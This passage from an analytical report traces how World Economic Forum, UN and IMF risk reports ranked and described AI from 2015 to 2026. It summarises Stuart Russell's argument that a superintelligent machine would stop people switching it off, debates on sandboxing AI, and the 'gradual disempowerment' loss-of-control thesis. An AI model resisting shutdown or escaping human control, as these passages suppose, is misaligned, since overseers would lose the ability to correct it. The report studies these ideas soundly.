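The two explanations are compatible. The work on nanotechnology probably explains the chapter and the Forum's interest in regulation, while Russell's involvement explains the passage on goals. Without him, the Forum might well have published a page on AI in 2015 that covered jobs, cars and weapons but not catastrophe.

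### The twelve technologies of 2017

The 750 experts surveyed on 29 risks in 2016 ranked the failure to limit and adapt to climate change highest for potential impact (Wharton School, 2016). That year the Forum also renamed the entry that mentioned AI from "Misuse of technologies" to "Adverse consequences of technological advances". The new definition covered unintended as well as intended harm, so respondents who feared an AI accident could now rate that risk under this entry. The entry did not reach the top five for likelihood or impact in 2016 or 2017.

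The next edition added a special set of questions on twelve emerging technologies, including AI and robotics, biotechnologies, geoengineering, blockchain and space technologies. Respondents rated how likely each technology was to bring benefits and how likely it was to have negative consequences. The average rating was 5.6 for benefits, which the World Economic Forum equated with a likelihood between 55% and 75%, and 3.8 for negative consequences, which it equated with a likelihood between 25% and 45%.

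Those averages cover all twelve technologies, not just AI, and they measure how likely harm is rather than how bad it would be. A respondent who thought AI had a small chance of ending civilisation would have given it a low score for harm. AI and robotics scored above average for both benefits and harms, as did biotechnologies and new computing technologies. No technology scored higher for harm than for benefit.

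Respondents singled AI out more clearly in answer to other questions. For each of the Forum's five categories of risk, they picked the three of twelve technologies they thought would worsen it most, and AI and robotics came first for economic, geopolitical and technological risks. They also picked the three most in need of better governance. More than 40% chose AI and robotics, and more than 40% chose biotechnologies. Random picks would have given each technology 25%, so the preference was clear but not overwhelming.

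Davis and Philbeck pointed out that governments already regulated biotechnology heavily, and that 196 countries had ratified a convention that covers it. But most countries governed AI only lightly, through rules on data or product safety written for other purposes. The high vote for AI may therefore reflect a gap in the law as much as a fear of the technology. News coverage may also have influenced the vote, since the Forum's analysis found that reporting on whether people should fear AI rose steadily between 2013 and 2016.

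The Forum also described the category in largely economic terms. It defined AI and robotics as the "development of machines that can substitute for humans", with an emphasis on thinking, multitasking and fine motor skills. If respondents had that definition in mind, it is unsurprising that they saw AI as the main driver of economic risk.

### "Some serious thinkers"

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2017* included a full chapter on AI by Davis and Philbeck, who were on the Forum's staff. They wrote that some "serious thinkers fear that AI could one day pose an existential threat", because a superintelligence might pursue goals that conflict with humanity's survival. Attributing this view to others was more cautious than the approach of the 2015 box, which had asserted in the Forum's own voice that the consequences could be catastrophic.

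The chapter then mostly set the fear aside, explaining that it applied to artificial general intelligence, which would match the full range of human abilities and did not yet exist. The systems in use were "narrow", built for particular problems such as trading shares or keeping a car in its lane, and most of the risks the chapter discussed came from them. Its examples included the stock market "flash crashes" of 2010 and 2015, an experimental Twitter account that its operators shut down after it made offensive remarks, and the possibility that one mistaken line of code in a weapon could kill someone. The chapter also warned that even these much less capable systems could operate outside human control.

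Some experts wanted to contain AI by running it in a "sandbox", an experimental space with no connection to outside systems. Davis and Philbeck observed that this would already be unworkable for several commercial services. The legal assistant ROSS, for example, needed access to online databases.

They returned to superintelligence before concluding. Predictions for when general intelligence would arrive ranged from the 2030s to never. Since such a system might work out how to improve itself, they thought it prudent, "or even morally obligatory", to consider how to avoid existential threats. Their conclusion called superintelligent systems "for now, only a theoretical threat", which made the danger sound more distant than the 2015 language had but did not dismiss it.

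Russell made the catastrophe argument most fully in a box, this time writing under his own name. He compared the problem to that of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and regretted it. He argued that people cannot state their objectives completely enough to rule out every undesirable way a machine could achieve them. The mathematician Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that people could turn off the power at strategic moments. Russell wrote that a superintelligent machine would probably have taken steps to prevent that.

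Russell also offered a possible solution, which the 2015 box had not. Engineers would give the machine the aim of fulfilling people's true objective without telling it what that objective is, and it would have to learn the objective gradually by watching what people do. Because it remained uncertain, it would have less reason to pursue a mistaken goal single-mindedly. It might even let someone switch it off, since a person reaching for the switch would be evidence that it had misunderstood the objective. Russell conceded that people's behaviour is a poor guide to what they value, because people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed. Since nobody would buy a household robot that cooked the cat for dinner, he hoped that companies making ordinary products would have an incentive to work on the problem early.

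Jean-Marc Rickli, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, wrote another box on autonomous weapons. He drew a lesson from AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Google's DeepMind had designed it to maximise its chance of winning, however narrow the margin. A weapon built on the same principle, he argued, would rate a victory that killed one enemy and one that killed a thousand equally, which would violate the legal requirement of proportionate force. Rickli also expected swarms of such weapons to overwhelm defences, giving countries more reason to strike first and less reason to rely on deterrence.

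The World Economic Forum gave AI a page in 2015 and a chapter in 2017, when its executive summary also mentioned the debate over machines with greater general intelligence than humans. The 2017 report gave a more detailed argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, but put it in a signed box, and the main text did not endorse it. The Forum may have become more sceptical, or the difference may simply reflect who wrote each part. Russell helped with the whole page in 2015, whereas Davis and Philbeck wrote the main text in 2017. They had read the researchers' work, since their endnotes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* three times and a book by Stuart Armstrong, who had written the AI section of the twelve-risks report.

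### Imagined shocks, 2018 to 2020

In the 2018 edition, the Forum introduced "future shocks", ten short scenarios meant to provoke thought rather than to predict. Two involved AI. In one, simple AI programs spread like weeds and gradually choke the internet. The Forum contrasted this with a superintelligence taking control from humans. In the other, AI-piloted drone ships fish illegally on such a scale that they wipe out a large share of the world's fish stocks.

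The 2019 edition had ten more scenarios, including one about systems that recognise and respond to human emotions and could be used to harm people in new ways. In 2020 the Forum discussed AI in a chapter on digital fragmentation, which focused mainly on cyber attacks, unequal access to the internet and the lack of shared rules for new technologies.

The Forum could have imagined almost anything for these scenarios, and it chose misbehaving software, illegal fishing and emotional manipulation. The losses could be very large, as in the fishing scenario, but in no scenario does AI kill people on a global scale or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The Forum's most catastrophic descriptions of AI in this period came in 2015 and 2017, when Russell contributed. In its survey, AI was an example within a broader technology entry until it received its own entry in 2024.

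## The World Economic Forum's reports since 2021

The January 2024 report gave AI its own entry, ranking it sixth among risks over the next ten years but 29th of 34 over the next two. Every edition since has also placed AI near the bottom of the short-term list and near the top of the long-term one.

### The entry and its ranks

| Edition | Entry that contained AI | Current year | Next two years | Long term |
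|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Adverse outcomes of technological advances | – | Outside top ten | 4th (five to ten years) |
| 2022 | Adverse outcomes of technological advances | – | Outside top ten | 8th (five to ten years) |
| 2023 | Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | – | Outside top ten | Outside top ten |
| 2024 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | – | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | Outside top ten | 31st | 6th |
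| 2026 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th | 30th | 5th |

A dash means that the Forum either asked no comparable question or did not list AI as a risk in its own right.

The long-term ranks for 2021 and 2022 are not comparable with the later ones. In those two editions the Forum asked when risks would become a critical threat to the world, and ranked them by the share of respondents who named each period. Fourth place in 2021 therefore reflects how many respondents expected trouble from new technologies in five to ten years, not how bad they thought it would be. The Forum headed that year's long-term column "existential threats", but the column also included the collapse of an industry and of social security systems, so the heading is weak evidence of a shift towards the catastrophe framing. From the 2023 edition, respondents rated severity instead. The fall from eighth place to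 outside the top ten may be due more to the new question than to a loss of interest in technology.

AI's jump in 2024 also came partly from a change in how the survey grouped technologies. Until then AI had shared an entry with biotechnology, geoengineering, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) listed AI separately and kept the others together under the "frontier" heading. In the ten-year ranking, AI came sixth and the other technologies 24th. In the two-year ranking, AI came 29th and the others last. Real alarm about AI presumably contributed to the jump too, since the Forum collected the answers in September and October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

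The definition has not changed since. It covers "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI" for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies, and it mentions generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In 2023, respondents said they were worried about false information, lost jobs, crime, biased decisions, weapons and the possibility that somebody would build a machine able to learn any human task. The definition is so broad that a person who expects mass unemployment and a person who expects human extinction could both enter a 7, and the average would not distinguish them. The sixth place therefore shows that the Forum's network took AI seriously, but not which of the four framings respondents had in mind.

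### Why two years and ten years differ so much

AI's two-year and ten-year scores are closer together than its ranks. In the 2024 edition, respondents gave AI an average score of 5.3 out of 7 for the next ten years. The World Economic Forum did not print the two-year average, but the published distribution of answers implies about 3.6. Only 12% of respondents gave AI a 6 or 7 for the next two years, compared with 51% for the next ten.

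On average, respondents scored 33 of the 34 risks as worse over ten years than over two, with inflation the only exception. AI climbed the ranking because its score rose by about 1.7 points, more than most others did, and because its two-year score was close to those of many other risks. War between states ranked fifth over two years with an average of 4.2, only about 0.6 points above AI in 29th place, so a fairly small change in opinion can move a risk many places.

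The Forum has offered two explanations for the gap. In 2024 it said AI's ten-year rank probably reflected the "systemic or even existential nature" of the risks as AI spreads through economies and political systems. In 2026 it suggested that the two-year rank was low because respondents saw AI's harms as still fairly distant, or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation.

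Distance in time explains the gap better than overlap between risks does. War and misinformation are also on the ten-year list, so respondents who file AI's harms under them could do so just as easily when asked about 2036. Overlap could therefore lower AI's score in both periods, but it does not explain why the score is so much higher in one of them. Responses to another question in the 2026 survey also suggest that distance matters. 32% of respondents expected a calm or stable outlook for technological risks over two years, and only 18% expected one over ten.

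AI's eighth place for 2026 is compatible with this, even though a distant danger should rank lowest in the nearest period, because that list counts single picks and not severity ratings. Geoeconomic confrontation, in which countries use tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against each other, led with 18%, and the other picks were spread so thinly that 4% was enough to put AI eighth. Unworried respondents lower a risk's average severity rating, but the 96% who chose something else could not lower the number of picks for AI. A small group that thinks an AI crisis is imminent can therefore lift AI into the top ten on a list of single picks while hardly affecting its place on a list based on average severity.

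### "From 30th to fifth"

The 2026 survey ranked AI 30th among risks for the period to 2028 and fifth for the period to 2036. Both ranks were one place higher than in the previous edition, up from 31st in the two-year ranking and sixth in the ten-year ranking. In January 2026 some press reports compared the two periods by mistake and said that AI had risen from 30th to fifth in a year.

In its key findings, the World Economic Forum called AI the risk with "the largest rise in ranking over time", which is easy to misread as a rise over successive reports. In the full sentence, the rise is from the two-year outlook to the ten-year outlook, but the same pages describe real annual changes in nearly identical language. Geoeconomic confrontation, for example, is "up eight positions from last year", and a chart shows which risks have climbed or fallen since 2025.

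The severity scores make the error look worse. AI averaged about 3.6 over two years and 5.3 over ten in the 2024 edition, and 3.50 and 5.28 in the 2026 edition. The Forum's respondents did not rate AI as more severe on average, even though AI systems improved enormously between the two editions and hundreds of millions of people started using them. AI rose one place in the ten-year ranking because natural resource shortages fell from fourth to sixth.

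A flat average could hide changes in opinion. The Forum surveys a different set of people each year, and the share of respondents from business fell from 48% in 2024 to 38% in 2026. Some respondents may also have become more worried while others became less so. Even so, these scores don't support the idea of a sudden panic about AI among the Forum's respondents in 2025.

### Who worries most

The 2024 edition broke down the ten-year ranking by the type of organisation respondents worked for.

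| Group | Respondents (approximate) | AI's ten-year rank |
|---|---|---|
| Private sector | 715 | 5th |
| Government | 183 | 5th |
| International organisations | 127 | 6th |
| Civil society | 152 | 8th |
| Academia | 276 | 9th |

Business and government respondents ranked AI directly behind four environmental risks. Academics also ranked false information, forced migration, social polarisation and cyber insecurity above it. Their lower ranking is some evidence against the idea that university researchers persuaded everyone else to fear AI. But "academia" here includes every discipline, and people from the few institutes that study AI catastrophe would be a very small share of the 276 respondents. The differences between groups may also be small, since the World Economic Forum printed each group's ranks but not its scores. All five groups ranked AI among their top ten risks over ten years,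 but none did over two years.

AI ranked 30th among two-year risks in the Forum's global survey in summer 2025, but business leaders in some countries ranked it much higher when considering their own country. In the Forum's separate Executive Opinion Survey, conducted between March and June 2025 for the 2026 report, over 11,000 executives in 116 economies chose from a list of 34 risks the five most likely to pose the biggest threat to their country in the next two years. AI came first in Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam, and second in Ghana and Saudi Arabia. It made the top five in 20 economies, including the United States, where it was fourth.

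This contrast may have several causes. Executives pick five national threats and may be thinking of competitors, customers and staff, whereas experts rate the severity of 33 global threats. Five of the 20 economies are in South-East Asia, where AI's average rank was fourth. The Forum does not explain why, but one possible reason is outsourcing. The Forum's 2024 report observed that the work most exposed to generative AI, such as information technology and finance, is also work that companies often send abroad. This would fit the Philippines well, but it is harder to apply to Kuwait.

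The results may also depend on how the Forum finds the executives it surveys. Local universities, business associations and research institutes run the survey in most economies, but the market-research company Dynata ran it in twelve, including Germany, Indonesia and the United States. AI reached the top five risks in five of those twelve, compared with 15 of the other 104. The difference could be real, since Dynata's economies are mostly rich ones where companies adopted AI early, but it could also come from the kind of person who answers a commercial survey. Because of this uncertainty, Germany's first place is weaker evidence about German business than it looks.

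### False information as a second route

A risk related to AI, "misinformation and disinformation" (false information that people spread by mistake or on purpose), also rose in the Forum's lists. It climbed 15 places to first in the two-year ranking for 2024, stayed first in 2025 and fell to second in 2026. In the ten-year ranking, it was fifth in 2024 and 2025 and fourth in 2026, one place above AI.

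The definition of this entry covers persistent falsehoods that spread widely through media networks and shift opinion towards "distrust in facts and authority", but does not mention AI. The Forum made that connection in its commentary. In the 2024 edition, it argued that easy-to-use AI tools had removed the need for specialist skills, so almost anyone could clone a voice or build a counterfeit website. Close to three billion people were due to vote over the following two years, in countries including India, Indonesia, Mexico and the United States. Convincing fakes could make losing voters doubt the result, and the Forum thought the resulting unrest might range from protests to terrorism or, in extreme cases, state collapse.

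The report also warned that governments trying to suppress falsehoods have to decide what is true, and that some would use that power against journalists and opponents. Much of the damage would not require a false video, because suggesting that a real one is fake may be enough.

The 2024 questionnaire explicitly linked misinformation to AI in one place. For the current year, respondents chose up to five risks from a separate list of 20, which included "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation". It came second with 53%, behind extreme weather with 66%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with AI's 4% in 2026, when respondents could choose only one risk.

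Seeing the phrase "AI-generated" may have influenced how respondents then rated false information in general, but it cannot fully explain the result. In the next edition, which had no special list, respondents chose from the same 33 risks for every period, and misinformation still ranked first for the two-year period.

It is impossible to say exactly how much of this rank should count as concern about AI. People lied in elections long before 2022, and respondents might have been thinking of politicians, foreign governments or social media companies. But misinformation rose steeply in the rankings just as generative AI became widely available, and the Forum explained it largely in terms of AI, so leaving it out would understate AI's place in the short-term lists. Counting it also makes misuse by people the highest-ranked AI-related harm in the near term.

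There was little evidence that deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio) had swung the 2024 elections. In 2026 the World Economic Forum called them "a relatively new phenomenon" in the 2024 campaigns and said they had since gained more influence. It took the phrase "super election year" from *The apocalypse that wasn't*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders of Harvard. The Forum also cited a finding that 87% of people in the United Kingdom worried about deepfakes affecting elections, but this doesn't show whether deepfakes had any effect.

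### From chip makers to lost jobs

The 2024 and 2026 editions each contain a full chapter on AI, but their emphasis differs greatly. The 2024 chapter, "AI in charge", starts with market concentration. According to the World Economic Forum, one American company, Nvidia, supplied 95% of the graphics chips used for machine learning, and the Dutch firm ASML reportedly held 90% of the market for the machines that print chips. Amazon and Microsoft together rented out more than half of the world's cloud computing.

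The Forum saw two dangers in this. If banks, hospitals and public services all rely on a few AI models, one flaw could disable many of them at once. And if a few companies control the technology, their pursuit of profit will determine how everyone else uses it. The Forum gave the example of medical data from a fitness tracker being used to set the wearer's insurance premium or help an employer monitor staff. Regulation might not help much, because large companies can afford to comply with a licensing scheme and small rivals often can't.

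The chapter also discussed inequality between countries. States without chips, data or specialists would miss many of AI's benefits for health and education and be less able to defend themselves against AI-assisted crime.

By 2026 market power had become a secondary topic. In "AI at large", the World Economic Forum discussed uneven access to AI and warned that owners of capital would collect most of the gains, but it focused mainly on jobs. In 2024 it had mostly left employment to a separate chapter on economic development.

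The 2026 chapter describes what could happen if companies automate jobs faster than new kinds of work appear. Productivity and unemployment would rise together, producing a "K-shaped" economy in which some people get richer while others get poorer. The political effects would grow once managers and professionals started losing their jobs, because these people have influence and expect security. They would also spend less and pay less tax, just when heavily indebted governments needed money to support them. The Forum imagines a "white-collar rust belt" in cities that now depend on office work.

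The Forum's job forecasts improved between its 2024 and 2026 reports. The 2024 report projected 69 million new jobs and 83 million lost over five years, a net loss of 14 million. The 2026 report projected 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. Both estimates come from the Forum's employer surveys and include causes other than AI, such as the move to clean energy. The 2026 report's gloomier tone rests on a different forecast, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The Forum took this forecast from a May 2025 article on the news site Axios, which reported a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. One executive's warning is weak support for a worst case, although the Forum presented it as the negative end of a wide range.

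The 2026 chapter also discusses what people would live for if machines did most of the work. Governments might use the profits of AI to pay everyone a basic income, but this would not give them a purpose. The Forum feared a "lost generation" of young people with no role in society. It cited a review of long-term studies which found that unemployment raises the risk of depression and anxiety, even in countries with welfare states, and that finding work again lowers it. This evidence only partly supports the Forum's fear, because the studies followed people who were out of work while most of their neighbours had jobs. Being unemployed could be quite different in a society where hardly anyone works.

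### Faster wars

The Forum's argument about war hardly changed between the 2024 and 2026 chapters. In both, commanders adopt AI because it speeds up decisions, but the speed leaves less time to notice a mistake. In the 2024 example, an AI system detects a rival's fighter jets near a border and treats them as an attack, though people would recognise ordinary posturing. In the 2026 example, an automated early-warning system misreads a missile test, the other side's AI responds, and a war starts that neither government intended. Countries also fear falling behind, which gives them a reason to deploy systems before testing them properly.

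The danger of bringing AI into the control of nuclear weapons seemed closer in 2026 than it had in 2024. In 2024 the World Economic Forum noted that governments had promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and concluded that if they brought AI in, the risk of escalation would rise sharply, with "potentially existential consequences". In 2026 it reported that countries were starting to use AI tools to manage their stockpiles and in some areas of nuclear command and control.

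The 2024 chapter also had a box on biological weapons. The Forum wrote that language models could explain the science and that other AI tools could help design a pathogen that is both deadly and highly contagious, though there is normally a trade-off between the two. The 2026 chapter covered the same threat in a sentence, with the warning that small groups might eventually have destructive power "once reserved for superpowers".

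The 2024 chapter meets the test for a catastrophic description because it connects AI with nuclear war and calls the possible result existential. It does so in the Forum's own voice, as the 2015 report did but the main text of the 2017 chapter did not. In the 2024 chapter, disaster would come from generals handing a dangerous decision to an unreliable machine, rather than from people losing control of a superintelligence, as in the 2015 report.

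### "The ultimate threat to societies"

The World Economic Forum returned to loss of control in its 2026 report. After several pages on jobs, purpose and deepfakes, it wrote, "The ultimate threat to societies is a loss of control to AI systems." The Forum argued that even if AI improves only in small steps, people will keep handing it tasks, and power will gradually shift from humans to machines over the next decade.

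Endnote 165 cites *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger, David Duvenaud and three other researchers. The paper argues that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Humanity could end up with little say over its future without any conflict with machines, through steps that may each look sensible to the people taking them.

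Kulveit and his colleagues think that slow progress can be dangerous too, because competition punishes any company or country that declines to hand work to AI. In the older argument about an intelligence explosion, slow progress removed much of the danger. One objection to their view is that people have regulated profitable technologies before, and voters who see their influence shrinking could demand a halt while they still have the power to get one. The main dispute is over whether voters would notice in time.

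Endnote 166 cites *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development*, an October 2024 commentary from RAND, an American research organisation. The Forum used it to support the point that progress could accelerate, leaving regulators even further behind, if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. The Forum added that the companies in charge might stop understanding how their own systems work. This is a weaker version of I. J. Good's idea from 1965, without the claim that the process ends in superintelligence.

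Research on existential risk had returned to the Forum's main text, eleven years after Stuart Russell helped to write its page on AI. The subtitle of the Kulveit paper contains the words "Systemic Existential Risks", but the Forum left them out of its passage, which mentions neither deaths nor permanent ruin. Read strictly, the sentence about the "ultimate threat" is less clearly catastrophic than the 2024 sentence about nuclear weapons, although readers who follow the endnote will find the stronger claim.

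The passage is also easy to miss, because it fills only two paragraphs, under the heading "Purpose in drift", and loss of control does not appear in the chapter's three opening summary points or the report's key findings. It had little influence on the Forum's advice. In 2024 the Forum had listed proposals aimed at the technology itself: licences for the most powerful models, limits on access to computing power, mandatory incident reports, and an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. In 2026 it named loss of control as the ultimate threat but mainly recommended retraining workers, extending social protection and educating the public. It also called, in one sentence near the end, for countries to coordinate on minimum safety standards, and compared the cooperation this would need with the safeguards on nuclear and biological weapons.

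## The United Nations and the International Monetary Fund

The World Economic Forum is a private foundation, so it could call loss of control to AI "the ultimate threat to societies" without consulting any government. The United Nations (UN) answers to its member states, as does the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble and monitors the world economy.

The IMF and the UN publish their reports without member states approving every sentence. IMF staff write the Fund's twice-yearly forecast, and its Executive Directors, who represent the member countries, discuss it before publication. They discussed the October 2026 edition of the *World Economic Outlook* (2026) on 28 September, about two weeks before it came out, and a disclaimer attributes the views in it to the staff alone. At the UN, specialists from several agencies reviewed the list of risks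 for the first Global Risk Report, and committees of the Secretary-General's senior officials then endorsed it.

This oversight probably makes official bodies more careful about whom they name. When the Forum warned about market concentration in 2024, it named Nvidia and Microsoft, among others. The UN lists the same danger as "technology-driven power concentration", but its definition mentions only "private companies". The IMF also has a narrower remit, and its staff would presumably struggle to justify a chapter on human extinction to the directors, even if they were worried about it. Official bodies can, however, ask governments for an official answer. The UN allowed one survey response from each of its 193 member states, and 83 responded.

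### The first UN survey

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a global risk report in 2021. The United Nations published the resulting *UN Global risk report 2024* (2025) in July 2025. The year in the title refers to the survey, which ran from February to May 2024, so the answers were more than a year old at publication.

The United Nations received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, from 136 countries. Most of the responses it discarded were from people who had stopped about halfway through. Risk experts and academics made up 39% of the final sample, civil society organisations 35%, companies 10%, and UN staff and governments about 8% each. Nearly half of the respondents were from Europe or North America.

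For the UN list, researchers extracted over 100 risks from more than 40 existing risk reports. A team at the University of Denver estimated how likely each was by 2050 and how much harm it would do, and UN officials settled on 28. The list therefore partly reflects risks that other institutions had already identified. Its entry for AI, "Negative Outcomes of AI and Frontier Technologies", is very close to the Forum's. The UN gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples, and does not mention loss of control.

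Respondents rated each risk from 1 to 7 for its likelihood by 2050 and for its severity, and the UN combined the ratings into an "importance" score. It presumably multiplied them, because the highest score was 37.2, for inaction on climate change, and two such ratings can add up to at most 14. AI came 17th with 31.0, the score a risk would get by averaging about 5.6 on both scales. The scores were so close that one more point would have put AI level with 13th place, and one fewer would have dropped it to 21st.

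A few months earlier, the Forum's respondents had ranked AI sixth among risks over the next ten years. The two surveys asked different questions, but who answered them may matter as much. The UN's sample was mostly academics, risk experts and civil society groups. In the Forum's survey, academics and civil society respondents had also ranked AI lower than business respondents did.

AI did come first on one measure. The UN asked respondents when each risk would do significant harm to a large part of humanity, and 42% chose the next one to seven years for AI, more than for any other risk. The headline of *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks*, published by the Canadian research institute IISD, reflects this result. But the question was about timing, not severity. Many of the risks that ranked above AI for importance could hardly have come first on this measure, because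 most respondents thought they were already happening. For example, 84% chose "currently occurring" for misinformation, and 70% chose it for inaction on climate change.

### Importance against preparedness

The UN also asked how well multilateral institutions, such as the UN, could deal with each risk. Respondents gave three more ratings from 1 to 7, for the institutions' ability to spot the danger early, to make it less likely and to limit the damage. The average of the three ratings is the preparedness score. AI scored 4.1, slightly below the 4.3 average for all risks and the eighth lowest. Each person answered these questions for only five randomly assigned risks, so a typical risk had at most about 200 ratings.

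The UN then plotted the risks on a chart by importance and preparedness. It used the term "Global Vulnerabilities" for the 11 risks, including AI, that were high in importance and low in preparedness.

| Risk | Importance | Preparedness | Global Vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 37.2 (1st) | 4.8 | No |
| Large-scale war | 32.6 (10th) | 4.3 | No |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 31.7 (14th) | 3.9 | Yes |
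| AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 (17th) | 4.1 | Yes |
| Spread of armed and criminal groups | 30.8 (18th) | 3.9 | No |
| Technology-driven power concentration | 30.8 (19th) | 4.1 | Yes |

Climate change ranks highest in importance but falls outside the shaded area because respondents thought institutions were better prepared for it than for any other risk. AI ranks far lower in importance but falls inside. The UN's respondents rated war higher than AI, but a reader who saw only the list of vulnerabilities would conclude that they worried more about AI.

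The scores don't fully explain which risks the UN classed as Global Vulnerabilities. The spread of armed and criminal groups, which the UN calls "proliferation of non-State actors", ranked one place above power concentration for importance, and institutions seemed less prepared for it. On those two measures, if power concentration is a Global Vulnerability, armed groups should be one too. The UN publishes no numerical cut-off, and ten of its 11 vulnerabilities fit neatly into technological, environmental and societal clusters, so the selection probably also involved judgement.

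The preparedness scores are also open to some doubt. The UN recruited civil society groups it had formally accredited and companies from its own business network, so these respondents were judging institutions they already worked with. They may have been generous, or they may have known the institutions' weaknesses unusually well. At the end of the report, Guterres made three commitments, none specifically about AI: a task team on misinformation, procedures for responding to complex global shocks, and a second survey by December 2026.

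### The second UN survey

The second report came out on 15 September 2026, with answers from 1,300 people in 155 countries about 28 risks. According to the key findings that the United Nations published with it, concern about AI and frontier technologies, including the concentration of power, "rose sharply". The findings do not include a new rank for AI. *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk*, a UN News article that allAfrica (2026) republished, adds that AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America. In 2024 AI was in the top ten in only two of seven regions: Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and North Africa and Western Asia.

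Respondents still thought institutions were badly prepared for AI. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reported that AI ranked 24th of 28 risks for preparedness, compared with 21st in the first survey. Geoengineering disasters and cybersecurity breakdown ranked even lower.

The rise seems inconsistent with the Forum's surveys, in which AI's average severity score for the next ten years hardly changed between the 2024 and 2026 editions. This may be because the UN's measure includes likelihood and the Forum's does not. Someone who watched AI spread through offices and armies over that period could reasonably have decided that serious harm was more likely but no more severe. The UN also surveyed different people, so part of the change may come from the sample.

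### From trading programs to share prices

The IMF covers AI in two regular reports, neither of which uses a poll. The *World Economic Outlook* forecasts growth, and the *Global Financial Stability Report* looks for weaknesses in banks and markets. The second report was treating AI as a risk by October 2024 at the latest, when a chapter examined its use in capital markets. One concern was correlated trading. If many investment funds rely on similar models trained on similar data, they may all try to sell the same assets at once and turn a market decline into a crash.

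The IMF's best-known claim about AI concerns jobs and comes from outside these reports. In a January 2024 paper, its staff estimated that almost 40% of jobs worldwide were exposed to AI. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the Fund, returned to the figure in October 2026 and called the effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami, but a tsunami nonetheless". Her figure included all the jobs that AI would affect, even those it would improve, so it was not a forecast that 40% of jobs will disappear.

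By October 2025 the IMF had turned to investment in AI. It considered higher tariffs the main risk to its growth forecast that month, and listed the AI boom first among four other risks. Its commentary, which the New York business chamber EACCNY reposted, compared the surge in investment with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. In January 2026 the IMF warned that markets could fall sharply if AI did not raise productivity as much as investors hoped, according to Central Banking's *Tech-driven global growth vulnerable to shocks, IMF warns*.

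After war in the Middle East pushed up oil prices, the IMF began to describe AI more as a support for growth. In April 2026 it said AI might put the world economy on a higher growth path. In July it described AI investment as a cushion against the war, as Asoodani (2026) reported in *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF*. In October it forecast growth of 3.1% for the year because AI investment was offsetting the energy shock, according to Lawder (2026) in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*.

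The more the world economy relies on AI spending, the more it would suffer if that spending stopped. The benefits of that spending are also concentrated, since the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. The October forecast assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, not that it will suddenly collapse.

### The October 2026 warning

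The October 2026 stability report highlights three rising risks: a fall in the price of AI-related assets, a sharper rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. The IMF's own summary, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), explains how disappointment in AI could spread.

Much of the danger comes from circular financing. Suppose a chip maker buys a stake in an AI developer, and the developer promises to spend heavily on the chip maker's products. The promise raises the chip maker's expected sales, which makes its shares more attractive and helps both companies borrow. If the developer then runs into trouble, the chip maker loses both part of its investment and some of its future sales, and the lenders hold riskier debt.

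IMF staff reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023. Investors had bought about $300 billion in shares and lent $650 billion in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. The companies that run the largest data centres were also borrowing more, and some investors had borrowed to buy AI shares. Higher bond yields could make these risks worse because they lead investors to value distant profits less, and AI companies' share prices depend heavily on such profits.

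Whether a fall in share prices becomes a financial crisis depends on how much strain lenders can take. In the Fund's adverse stress scenario, banks holding 22% of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The scenario covers stress in general, so the figure does not isolate the effect of an AI crash.

Vamvakidis and Wu write that in more than 70% of reported cases so far in 2026, software providers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers exploited it. The share was less than half that in 2021, when providers typically had close to 300 days. They don't say how much of the change is due to AI, and they expect advanced models to speed up defence as well as attack. A successful attack on a large bank, payment system or cloud provider could stop people from making payments or reaching their deposits.

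The IMF recommends familiar financial regulation for both dangers: limits on borrowing in the AI sector, capital requirements and concentration limits for banks exposed to it, better reporting of cyber incidents, and regular tests of whether financial institutions could withstand an attack.

### Catastrophic wording

The UN and the IMF give different reasons to worry about AI in their regular outlooks. The UN's first report emphasises social and political harm and weak international rules. The IMF's concern has moved from trading programs to investment and cyberattacks, while its leaders have continued to discuss jobs in their speeches. Most of these concerns fall under the economic and security framings.

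The first UN report uses the word "catastrophic" for the possible long-term effects of environmental risks and for an imagined cybersecurity breakdown that plunges "billions of people into digital darkness", but not for AI. In its four scenarios for the years to 2050, AI is mostly a tool that richer countries use to track environmental change or that governments learn to manage together. The second report's key findings do not describe AI in catastrophic terms either.

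At a press briefing in June 2023, Guterres cited scientists and developers who considered AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war, and urged governments to take them seriously. His officials did not include this warning in the definition they asked respondents to rate the following year.

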